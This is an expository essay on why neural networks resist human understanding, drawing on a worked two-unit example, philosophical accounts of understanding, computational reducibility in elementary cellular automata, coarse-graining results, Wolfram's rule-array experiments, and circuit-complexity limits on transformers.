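# Why neural networks are hard for people to understand: complexity, computational reducibility and learnable representations

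## What does it mean for a person to understand a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a large collection of stored numbers. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, set those numbers by adjusting them until the program did its task well. Neural networks recognise faces, translate between languages, play board games and answer questions in ordinary prose. Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but specialists mostly cannot explain why a large network gave a particular answer or predict what it will do with an unusual input.

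People disagree about why neural networks are hard to understand. One view is that they are hard for the same reasons as anything else. They are complex, and there may be no quicker way to find out what they compute than to run them. On this view, their inner workings also look strange, but people have got used to strange things before, given time and the right mathematics. Whether this view is correct depends a good deal on what "understand" means, and that question is easier to answer with a small network as an example.

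### Inside a network

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and a stored constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and one run through all the layers in order is called a forward pass.

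Here is a network small enough to print. It receives two numbers, a and b, and has two units in its middle layer:

```
unit 1 = max(0,  1.98a − 2.01b + 0.01)
unit 2 = max(0, −1.99a + 2.02b − 0.02)
output = 0.51 × unit 1 + 0.49 × unit 2
```

With a = 7 and b = 3, unit 1 comes to 7.84, unit 2 to zero, and the output to 3.9984. The forward pass takes thirteen elementary operations: six multiplications, five additions or subtractions, and two comparisons with zero. The eight stored numbers are made up, but they are slightly inexact, as trained values often are.

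Training is the automatic procedure that sets the network's numbers, called weights. It starts with random weights. For each example, it runs the network, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It may repeat these steps millions of times. The code for this can fit on a few screens, and students learn to read it in an introductory course. They can understand all of it and still have no idea what the trained weights do.

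The networks behind chatbots are language models. They take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for each token that might come next. In a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore does about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without rest would need about 4,400 years to produce one token and 4.4 million years to produce a thousand-token answer. Reading the weights aloud at one a second would take about 2,200 years.

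### Format and size

In *Research agenda*, Erik Jenner (2023) proposed a mathematical theory of simplified descriptions of computations. He started from the fact that nobody can look at a network's weights and tell what the network is doing. He gave at least two reasons for this: people are not good at thinking in terms of weights, and networks are often huge.

The small network above illustrates the format problem. It has only eight numbers, yet few readers will have seen at a glance what they are for. The network computes roughly the distance between a and b. When a is larger, unit 1 gives about twice the difference and the output halves it. When b is larger, unit 2 does the same job. With this explanation, the same eight numbers make sense.

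Size is a separate problem that a better format does not solve. Jenner illustrated this with decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions and among the easiest formats in computing to read. Mathematically, neural networks are decision trees. In the small example, the tree branches on which unit is active. If it is unit 1, the output is 1.0098a − 1.0251b + 0.0051, and if it is unit 2, the output is 0.9898b − 0.9751a − 0.0098. For a narrow range of nearly equal inputs, neither is active and the output is zero. This tree is arguably clearer than the original network. But a network with 300 such units can have as many as 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits, and a flow chart with that many endings would not help anyone understand the network. Jenner expected any system that does well on complicated tasks to have the same size problem, whatever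 the system is made of.

Jenner's remedy was the one that people already use on large software. They come to understand the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, by learning what its main modules are and how these interact, rather than by reading the source code from top to bottom. Jenner wanted a general theory of such abstractions, meaning simpler computations whose steps mirror those of a more detailed one. He considered his framework a good way to think about size but admitted that it was less suited to format, which he suggested might need separate treatment.

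### The claim

A commenter on Jenner's post thought that people talk about the human-understandability of networks "as if it was magic", and asked how much there is to it beyond a network's complexity and the computational reducibility of its dynamics. A computation is reducible when someone can get its result in far fewer steps than the computation itself takes. The commenter granted that people find some ways of representing information more intuitive than others, but said they can learn new ones, such as linear algebra or category theory, which would look pretty alien to a hunter-gatherer.

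That is nearly the whole comment. The commenter gives no evidence and phrases the claim as a question, so it has a mild reading (there is not much more to it) and a strong one (there is nothing more to it). The comment is still worth considering because the commenter defined understanding something as being able to work with it and model it accurately in sufficient detail. The people who must be able to do this are intelligent, but not extremely rare geniuses.

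One extraordinary mathematician who can see what nobody else can isn't enough to show that people can understand a neural network. An untrained person who is baffled by a matrix doesn't show that they can't, since intelligent people can take a course. Referring to "people" still leaves open how many years of study are allowed and whether a team counts. Few programmers, if any, know the whole Linux kernel, but together they work with it very well.

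Anyone with a fast enough computer can predict a network perfectly by running it, but nobody thinks that amounts to understanding. The commenter's definition must therefore also require that the prediction come from what the person knows, with an amount of effort a person can manage. With that condition added, it is a good enough working definition to say that understanding a system means being able to work with it and predict it accurately at a chosen level of detail.

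### The level of detail

If someone notices that the small network gives the distance between a and b, do they understand it? For whole numbers from 0 to 10, this rule is always within 0.14 of the network's output, so anyone who only needs the answer to the nearest whole number can use the rule without the weights.

The distance rule does not predict the network's output to two decimal places. The inputs 7 and 3 give 3.9984, while 3 and 7 give 3.9935, and the rule cannot explain the difference. The error is larger for large inputs. If a and b are both 1,000, the rule predicts zero and the network outputs 14.69. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network does, only for small whole numbers and only to the nearest whole number. Someone who knows the rule can therefore pass one test of understanding and fail another, so we can't say whether she understands the network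 until we specify the level of detail and the range of inputs.

Jenner distinguished two kinds of detail that a description can leave out. The first is about the output, as when a description keeps only the leading digits. The second is about how the computation is done, as when a sketch of a program includes a step that sorts a list but doesn't specify the sorting method. The description "distance" leaves out both kinds, because it gives the output only approximately and doesn't mention the two units.

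It is less obvious that the hidden units matter. Jenner imagined a simple program that is guaranteed to closely approximate a network's behaviour but uses an entirely different algorithm. He thought such a program would still be massively useful. He cared about the network's internal structure because he hypothesised that, for complicated computations, approximating that structure is the most tractable way to approximate the behaviour reliably across many inputs. His only support for this was that it seemed plausible and held in some examples.

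The other half of the working sense gives a firmer reason. Suppose someone wants to alter the small network so that it gives zero whenever b is clearly the larger number. If they know that unit 2 handles that case, they can replace 0.49 with zero and leave everything else unchanged. Knowing only that the network computes distance would not tell them what to change. A person who wants to change a network, and not just predict its output, usually needs to know some of its mechanism.

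### Other accounts of understanding

Philosophers and computer scientists have offered other definitions, and the small network sorts them out quite well.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton gave a strict standard for understanding a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The small network meets this standard because it takes only thirteen steps, but the language model would take a person several thousand years. Lipton noted that the standard doesn't favour any one kind of model, since a linear formula with enough terms or a deep enough decision tree also fails it, while a compact neural network may pass. He and Jenner agree on that much. But simulatability seems to miss what most people want from understanding.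 Someone could work through the thirteen steps repeatedly without noticing that the results are distances. The standard also wrongly implies that nobody understands the Linux kernel.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, proposed a nearly opposite criterion. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he held that a theory is intelligible to scientists when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures the molecules of a heated gas moving faster and hitting the walls of a closed vessel harder can tell, without solving any equation, that the pressure will rise. Similarly, a person who understands the small network can tell that swapping a and b, or adding one to both, will barely change the output. De Regt tied intelligibility to skill, so a theory may be intelligible to one generation of scientists and not to the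 one before. This is consistent with the second half of the comment, in which people learn new representations. His test is qualitative, though, so someone could pass it while getting the numbers badly wrong.

Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that a person understands a thing better when they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, "the distance between a and b" replaces eight numbers, or a table with 121 rows if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) examines what makes one explanation of a network better than another. It draws on Wilkenfeld to link compression with comprehension, and argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them.

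People can hold only a little in mind at once, so compression is probably how they meet the working sense of understanding. Defining understanding as compression is riskier, because a short, elegant account may be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that explained what appeared to be the same network, trained on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms. Elegance alone would not have shown which group to believe, but predictions about new inputs, or about what happens when someone alters a unit, might.

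### Description length and run cost

The comment attributes the difficulty of understanding neural networks to complexity and a lack of reducibility, and it helps to define a quantity for each. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest complete description in a given language. The running time of a system is the number of steps needed to get its result by carrying out its computation.

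If each weight in the 70-billion-weight model takes up 16 bits, a common choice, the weights total 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. The model's description length is at most that plus a little code to specify how the weights fit together, and it might be much shorter. Running the model takes about 140 billion operations per token.

In a dense network, description length and the number of operations rise together, since each weight adds about two operations. In other cases, one can be large while the other is small. A table of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, but finding the result of any one toss takes a single lookup. (A large table can also have a short description. A table of the distances between all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but a one-line rule generates them all.) A program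 that determines whether White can force a win at chess by playing out every possible game needs only a page or two of code, but no computer could finish running it. A person can understand every line of that program and still not know whether White can force a win.

Some trained networks are in a similar position to the chess program. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. If someone could repeat its training exactly, including the random starting weights and the rounding of each sum, the training program and its random seed would be enough to reproduce every weight in the network. Together they would be a complete description of the network, and a far shorter one than the weights. But this description is useless to anyone who wants to know why the network prefers one move to another, because getting the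 weights from it means repeating the whole training run. A short description therefore does not make a network easy to understand if unfolding it takes too much computation, and the commenter was right to name reducibility as well as complexity.

The length of an explanation also depends on the language it is given in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate three measures of simplicity: how many entities an explanation posits, how many bits it takes to state, and how long the shortest program that generates it is. They measure the bits relative to a background theory, meaning what one already takes as known. "Distance" is a short explanation only for somebody who has the concept. When a learner acquires a new concept, the explanation she needs gets shorter, even though the network hasn't changed. But between any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of a thing differ by at most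 a fixed amount, roughly the length of a dictionary from one language into the other. A learner has to learn the dictionary only once and can then use it on everything, as a course in linear algebra is supposed to allow. Because the difference is bounded, no change of notation can give a truly patternless table a short description.

### Three things to test

With these quantities the comment breaks into three claims that researchers can check separately.

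One hypothesis is that complexity makes systems hard to understand. If so, when people are given systems in the same format that take similar amounts of computation to run, they should make more mistakes on those with longer descriptions. Another is that irreducibility makes systems hard to understand. If so, when the descriptions are equally short, people should do worse on the systems that have no shortcut, however well they know the rules.

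The remaining claim, that learning can remove the difficulty of an unfamiliar format, is the most contentious of the three. In *Beyond Human* (2021), the media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi describes deep learning as a computational procedure no longer constrained by human modes of representation. Even if a network reaches its answers without regard for human concepts, people may still be able to build concepts that fit it afterwards, though it would be rash to assume that they always can. The philosophers Crook and Kästner, who discuss networks as models of the brain, are more hopeful. They accept that networks are difficult to understand but deny that there is any fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how much understanding it can give. Their view counts against the idea that successful networks have to be opaque, but it doesn't show that people can learn the formats in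 which those networks work.

Researchers could test the format claim by training people in an unfamiliar representation until they are fluent, then seeing what difficulty remains. On the strong reading of the comment, a system's description length and the amount of computation needed to run it should account for all the remaining difficulty. A counterexample would be two systems that match on both measures but differ greatly in how hard fluent people find them.

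## When can a computation be predicted without running it?

The idea of computational reducibility comes from the study of cellular automata, which are among the simplest systems that behave in complicated ways. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At each step all the cells update at once, and each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule lists eight outcomes, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied these "elementary" automata in the 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each list of outcomes as a binary number.

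A person can learn one of these rules in a minute, but knowing it often does little to help them predict what the automaton will do. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through the n steps. He conjectured that most complex-looking automata are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature, which would explain why so many things are hard to model.

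Here are the first nine rows of two elementary automata, each starting from a single black cell:

```
rule 90              rule 30
........#........    ........#........
.......#.#.......    .......###.......
......#...#......    ......##..#......
.....#.#.#.#.....    .....##.####.....
....#.......#....    ....##..#...#....
...#.#.....#.#...    ...##.####.###...
..#...#...#...#..    ..##..#....#..#..
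.#.#.#.#.#.#.#.#.    .##.####..######.
#...............#    ##..#...###.....#
```

### A shortcut for rule 90

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the new value is the exclusive or (XOR) of the neighbours' values. This is the same as adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 2 (addition modulo 2), so 1 + 1 = 0.

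Over a few hundred rows, the rule produces triangles inside triangles. A little algebra is enough to find the colour of a cell a thousand rows down, though how to do so isn't obvious from the picture. Let x(i) be the starting value of cell i.

```
after 1 step:    x(i−1) + x(i+1)
after 2 steps:   [x(i−2) + x(i)] + [x(i) + x(i+2)]  =  x(i−2) + x(i+2)
after 4 steps:   [x(i−4) + x(i)] + [x(i) + x(i+4)]  =  x(i−4) + x(i+4)
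```

In the second line, x(i) appears twice and cancels, because x(i) + x(i) is zero modulo 2 whatever the cell's colour. After two steps, a cell is therefore the XOR of the cells that were two places to its left and right. Applying this two-step formula twice cancels the middle cell again and gives a formula for four steps. We can keep doubling the number of steps in this way, so after 2^k steps a cell is the XOR of the initial values of the cells 2^k places to its left and right.

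Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six sweeps along the row replace a thousand steps. The reduction in work is even greater for a single cell. Its value after 1,000 steps is the sum of 64 starting cells, which takes 63 additions, while running the rule means computing the 500,500 values, including the final one, that lead to the answer. For a whole row, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) says that simulating rule 90 for n steps takes time on the order of n², while writing down the nth row directly takes time on the order of n.

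Rule 90 was reducible before anyone did this algebra, but whether a particular person can predict it depends on whether she knows arithmetic modulo 2 or can invent it. She can't use the shortcut without that representation, so reducibility and learnable representations are connected here, although the comment treats them as separate matters.

### Rule 30 and the missing shortcut

Rule 30 looks only slightly different from rule 90. Each cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR its right neighbour). *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives the rule in arithmetic modulo 2 as a + b + c + bc, where a is the left neighbour, b the cell and c the right neighbour. The product bc prevents the cancellation that made rule 90 easy to predict. After two steps the formula contains products of three cells, and nobody has found a short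 formula for n steps.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the column of cells below Rule 30's single black starting cell. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule to reach that cell takes about n² cell updates. The column has no repeating pattern in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black.

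These questions are still open, and progress on them has been modest. The preprint *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if rule 30 starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. In rule 90, by contrast, the middle column stays white for ever if the starting row has two black cells with one white cell between them. Condrey attributes the difference to the OR in rule 30. He makes no claim about columns that end up alternating between black and white, so it remains open whether the column in Wolfram's questions does this.

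Even if the column never repeats, it could still have a shortcut. Wolfram describes another automaton whose centre column never repeats, although the nth cell depends only on whether the number of 1s in the binary form of n is odd or even. When n is a billion, finding the cell takes reading 30 digits and keeping track of one bit. For rule 30, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite-state machine would need at least 8,191 states to give the colour of the nth cell by reading the binary digits of n, starting from the last. This bound is based on the first 131,072 cells of the column. It rules out small machines of this kind, but not larger ones or other methods.

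Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists, and someone may still find one. Wolfram compares this to the digits of π. Until the 1990s, people assumed that computing the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it without them, although doing so still takes at least on the order of n steps.

An undiscovered shortcut is as useless as a nonexistent one to someone trying to predict rule 30 today, but the distinction matters for the comment. If its author meant that a system is hard to understand when no shortcut exists, we can't yet say that rule 30 is an example, because nobody knows whether it has one. If the author meant that a system is hard to understand when people don't know a shortcut, rule 30 is a good example, but the difficulty then depends partly on what mathematicians have discovered so far.

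### A definition of irreducibility

To prove that a system has no shortcut, we first need an exact definition of a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye found the informal definition too strict. Suppose a program computes slightly altered versions of all the rows in order and corrects only the last one. It never produces the true intermediate rows, so it counts as another way to the answer under the informal definition. But it saves no work, so nobody would call it a shortcut.

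They also rejected definitions based on how complex each row is. In an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of a black strip at every step, row n takes more and more bits to describe as n grows, because the description has to include n, but it is trivial to predict. Conversely, a yes-or-no answer is as simple as possible, however much work it takes to compute. For any single n, the fastest program just prints the stored answer, so a useful definition has to be about one program that works for every n.

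Their definition starts from the fastest program that produces row 1, row 2, row 3 and so on in order. Let T(n) be the number of steps it takes to reach row n, so that T(n)/n is its average time per row. Another program counts as an approximation of this simulation if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to row n it writes down, in order, pieces of data r(1), r(2) and so on up to r(n−1).
- One fixed procedure can turn any r(i) into row i, in a number of steps that grows more slowly than T(i)/i.

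An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that can produce row n, for every n, is an approximation of the simulation.

If T(n) is of the order of n², the conversion time must grow more slowly than the length of the row. The procedure can then change a few cells but can't compute the row from scratch, so the data must already contain nearly all of the row. This makes precise the idea that any other method has to follow roughly the same path.

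Informally, having to follow the path and having no faster method are separate ideas, but under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition the second can be proved from the first. Take any program that computes row n of an irreducible automaton for every n, and make it pause after each r(i) to work out row i. Each conversion takes much less than the average time per row, so all n of them add a negligible amount to the total. The altered program produces all the rows in order, so it is a simulation and can't be faster than the fastest one. The original program therefore can't be faster either, except by a constant factor, so even a program that ran a hundred times faster for every n would not count against irreducibility.

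Computer scientists can prove that some functions have no large shortcut. For example, a computer can work out some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in n². But theorists construct such functions for the proof. Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that even one explicit system is irreducible, and listed rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number and the factorial of n as candidates.

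### Rule 110

Rule 110 produces small moving patterns that travel across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that, given a suitable starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer can. Because Rule 110 is universal in this sense, no method can decide for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear.

Rule 110's universality doesn't by itself prove that it is irreducible. The colour of a cell after n steps can always be computed by running the rule, and irreducibility is about how much faster another method could be. A universal system may also imitate other machines inefficiently. If rule 110 needed an enormous number of steps to imitate one step of an ordinary computer, someone might predict it quickly by working out what it was imitating and running that instead. Cook's construction was extremely slow, but in 2006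 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that rule 110 can imitate other machines efficiently, and therefore that predicting it is P-complete.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest of these to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. Rule 90 is easy to divide because a cell's value after 1,000 steps is the sum of 64 known values, which processors can add in pairs in six rounds. Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so a comparably drastic speedup for it would speed up every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

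Even if they are right, a smaller saving might still exist, such as a method that takes n steps where running the rule takes n². P-completeness also concerns starting rows in general, so particular rows can still be easy. For example, Rule 110 is trivial to predict from an all-white row, and a person may care only about easy rows.

### When a simpler computation keeps in step

People usually want less than an exact prediction of every cell. Even if there is no shortcut for predicting a system's full state, there may be one for predicting part of it.

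In *Research agenda*, Jenner gave a condition for when a simpler computation mirrors a more detailed one. The detailed computation has a set of states and a step that takes each state to the next. An abstraction is a function that discards some of the information in a state, together with a simplified step that works on what remains. The two computations stay in step if

```
abstract(step(x)) = simplified_step(abstract(x))    for every state x
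```

In other words, taking a step and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail and then taking the simplified step. Mathematicians say the two operations commute.

For example, suppose a program holds a whole number and multiplies it by 7 at each step. The last digit is a good abstraction, because each last digit depends only on the one before. Starting from 1, the last digits run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat. After 1,000 steps the number has 846 digits, and it ends in 1 because 1,000 is a multiple of 4. The leading digit is not a good abstraction. Both 12 and 15 begin with 1, but seven times 12 is 84 and seven times 15 is 105, so the leading digit alone doesn't determine the next one.

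Jenner pointed out that two useless abstractions always meet the condition. One keeps the whole computation. The other maps every state to the same state, so it is always correct but gives no information. To exclude them, he required an abstraction to be as small as possible, on some measure of size or complexity, and to help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. He admitted that the vagueness of these requirements hid much of the difficulty.

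A reader objected in the comments that real abstractions are almost always leaky, meaning that they meet the condition only approximately. The reader thought the problems caused by leaks should be central to the subject, and estimated that a safety result would have about a 20% chance of being useful if it held only for exact abstractions. The distance rule for the small network in the previous section is also leaky.

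Jenner agreed that almost no abstraction people use on neural networks would meet the condition perfectly. He accepted that small errors might accumulate and grow, though he was unsure how serious that would be. But some problems, such as how to find an abstraction efficiently, arise even when the abstraction is exact, and he thought it reasonable to study those first as long as the lessons carry over to inexact ones. They disagreed about whether the lessons do carry over, and neither had evidence. Exact abstractions are common enough to study in cellular automata, at least.

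### Coarse-graining the elementary automata

Coarse-graining means replacing groups of detailed states with single states. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a fixed table to turn each block into one coarse cell. They then looked for a new automaton that kept in step with the old one exactly, with one coarse step for every N original steps. (Jenner's condition, as he first wrote it, pairs steps one to one, which he listed as a limitation.)

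One useful result is for Rule 184, a crude model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting automaton has three states and correctly tracks the movement of traffic jams and stretches of empty road, but it doesn't record which of the two places a lone car occupies.

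Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some whose behaviour looks random. One of these is rule 146, under which a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only when its whole block was black. The coarse automaton was rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 is easy to predict because its solid black regions only shrink, at a steady rate from both ends.

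Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row on the step before, and those five only from seven on the step before that. A solid block of three after three steps therefore needs nine solid black cells at the start. But this prediction leaves out almost all the detail. In a random starting row, only about one in 512 stretches of nine cells is solid black, so the coarse picture is nearly all white after a single coarse step, while the individual cells keep changing in an apparently random way.

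Israeli and Goldenfeld called the detail lost here relevant, because changing one mixed block in rule 146 to another can have effects that spread without limit, even though the coarse picture stays exactly the same. In other cases the effects of a change die out after a few steps, so merging the two blocks loses only irrelevant detail. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce rule 146's 64 possible blocks to 62 without affecting its long-run behaviour. But an automaton that keeps all the long-run behaviour is as complex as the original, and they always had to discard relevant detail to turn a complex automaton into a simple one.

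They found the same pattern in rule 110. With blocks of twelve cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks as irrelevant, which left a smaller automaton that was still complex. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This reduction works because the sequence 01010 can occur in a starting row but rule 110 never generates it, so a coarse cell that is black only for that sequence is white from the first coarse step onwards. The prediction is correct but, as they acknowledged, trivial. It is close to Jenner's abstraction with a single state.

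A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who left some entries of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell kept its colour, the automaton had a coarse version with four colours in which nothing ever changes. That version correctly records where three kinds of permanent structure are, and omits the more complicated activity around them. So a system that can carry out any computation can also have features that a person can predict at a glance, although it helped that Israeli and Goldenfeld chose the missing entries.

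Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded from results like these that irreducibility is a poor measure of the complexity that matters in physics. Zwirn and Delahaye, by contrast, speculated that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, consciousness could not be understood, because understanding means being able to predict the outcome or at least anticipate it intuitively. Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples count against that inference, since someone may be able to anticipate much about a system without predicting its full state. But their only proven example of an irreducible elementary rule that can be simplified is rule 110, whose reduction is trivial, and it counts as proven only because they treated every universal automaton as irreducible. Nobody knows whether there is a shortcut for predicting the full behaviour of rule 146 or the other complex rules they simplified.

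Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 of the rules. Twelve of these were rule 30, rule 45, rule 106 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. The other four were rule 154 and its counterparts, which behave much more simply, so failure to coarse-grain a rule isn't a reliable sign that it is complex. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. They reasoned that the rule for large blocks has a huge table but a very short description, because running the original rule generates the table. They tested randomly generated automata and found that the shorter a rule's description was relative to its table, the more often a coarse version existed. This held even when they allowed only tables that made half the states black and half white, which excludes trivial cases like the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0. They could not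 prove that the pattern holds in general.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) presents a faster search for cases in which one elementary automaton coarse-grains to another. The search covered every block size up to seven and found 56 new pairs, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same 16 rules still have no known coarse version, and whether they have one remains an open question.

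Even for rule 30, some questions can be answered without running it. If each cell of the starting row is black or white with equal probability, every cell at every later step is also black with probability one half. This is because the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell enters its formula only through an XOR, so it flips the result with probability one half. As *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* points out, this applies only to random starting rows. When rule 30 starts from a single black cell, nobody has proved that the proportions of black and white cells in the centre column approach one half.

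## Are the computations in trained networks reducible?

Unlike the elementary automata, trained networks are selected for producing useful results. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argued that even so, they usually contain no orderly mechanism for producing those results. In his view, simple programs behave in so many complicated ways that training only has to find one whose behaviour happens to fit the examples. He compared a trained network to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. Anyone can look at each stone, but the pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there and how they fitted.

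### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram started with an ordinary network of about 100 parameters, which learned a function of one number with sudden jumps. He then cut most of the connections, so that each unit took input from at most two others, and trained this "mesh" network in the usual way. It still learned the function. The mesh was simple enough to show every activation in one picture, but he found it hard to tell what the network was doing.

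Wolfram next replaced the numbers with black and white cells. In what he calls a rule array, each row of cells determines the next, as in a cellular automaton, but either of two rules can be assigned to each cell at each step. In one experiment the rules were rule 4 and rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell, lasts exactly 50 steps and then dies out. To train the array, he switched the rule at one random place, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times.

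The method reached the goal easily. A few of the arrays it found were simple, but most produced an elaborate pattern that just seemed to end at the right moment. The task has a very simple solution that this kind of training normally doesn't find. A lone black cell stays black under rule 4 and turns white under rule 146, so an array that uses rule 4 everywhere except at one well-chosen place will end the pattern on time.

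The same kind of training, with 50,000 random changes, produced arrays that computed the original jumping function, with the position of a black cell standing for the number. Again Wolfram could see no mechanism. He also compared different arrays that compute the same small logical function, such as the rule 30 update. When he built an array step by step from the formula, he could follow how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the ones that training found. The smallest possible arrays looked random. So the shorter description was the harder one to read, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that length explains the difficulty. (Wolfram judged readability by eye, though, and someone with practice in reading rule arrays might judge differently.)

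From these experiments he concluded that there is a trade-off. People can only understand a system if it is computationally reducible, and requiring this of machine learning would rule out the irreducible processes that he thinks it draws on. He allowed for an exception, because irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility. A gas behaves simply although its molecules do not, and large networks might have similar regularities. He wasn't sure that these would explain much about how a network processes information. If he is right, regulations that call for perfect explanations of neural networks will come to look misguided, as the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out.

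### From rule arrays to ordinary networks

The weakest step in this argument is the one from "complicated" to "irreducible". Wolfram wrote that we can expect his trained systems to be irreducible, but he did not prove that any of them lacks a shortcut. Rule 90 also looks complicated, yet algebra gives a shortcut for predicting it, and rule 146, one of the two rules he combined, has a coarse version that is easy to predict. Irreducibility is also a claim about how the work grows with the number of steps, and in an array of fixed size that number cannot increase. The array for the rule 30 update has only eight possible inputs, so a table with eight rows predicts its output perfectly, though nobody has explained how the array produces that output.

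The search method may also cause some of the messiness in these solutions. Besides making random changes to his arrays, Wolfram tried a second method, testing every possible single change and making the best one. On a lifetime problem, starting from a uniform array, this produced a solution he called very "mechanical". On the jumping function it soon got stuck. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, is like this second method because it always moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest. But it makes tiny adjustments to all the weights at once, which is impossible in an array of on-off choices. The arrays produced by random changes are therefore a poor guide to what gradient descent will find.

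Random changes can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfram trained the mesh network by gradient descent and couldn't interpret that either. But he chose networks close to the smallest that could do the job, and his own arrays suggest that the smallest solutions are the hardest to interpret. Larger networks may have room for more orderly solutions. Also, failing to see a mechanism in a picture is weak evidence that there is none, since even the two-unit network that computes distances looks arbitrary until someone explains it.

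### A fixed number of layers

One forward pass may be less irreducible than Wolfram's argument suggests, because the number of steps that must happen in sequence doesn't grow with the length of the text. The networks behind chatbots are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text in parallel. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

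Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem about circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate tests whether the number of its inputs that are 1 reaches a set number (or whether it stays below that number). TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers for every input length n and a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of n. The paper proves that transformers can solve only problems in this class, assuming that every number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits and that its small networks need little memory. It also requires the circuits to be "uniform", meaning that one program with little memory can generate the circuit for any input length.

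TC⁰ lies inside P. If the two classes differ, no transformer can solve a P-complete problem exactly on all inputs in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of solving systems of linear equations. The same limit applies to predicting rule 110, which is P-complete. The colour of a cell after t steps depends on 2t + 1 starting cells, and if the classes differ, no transformer can compute that colour from those cells in one pass for every starting row and every t.

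This conclusion depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer with 100 layers could in principle apply rule 110 once per layer and be right for every t up to 100. And the theorem covers only exact solutions, so a transformer might still be right on most of the rows it is given.

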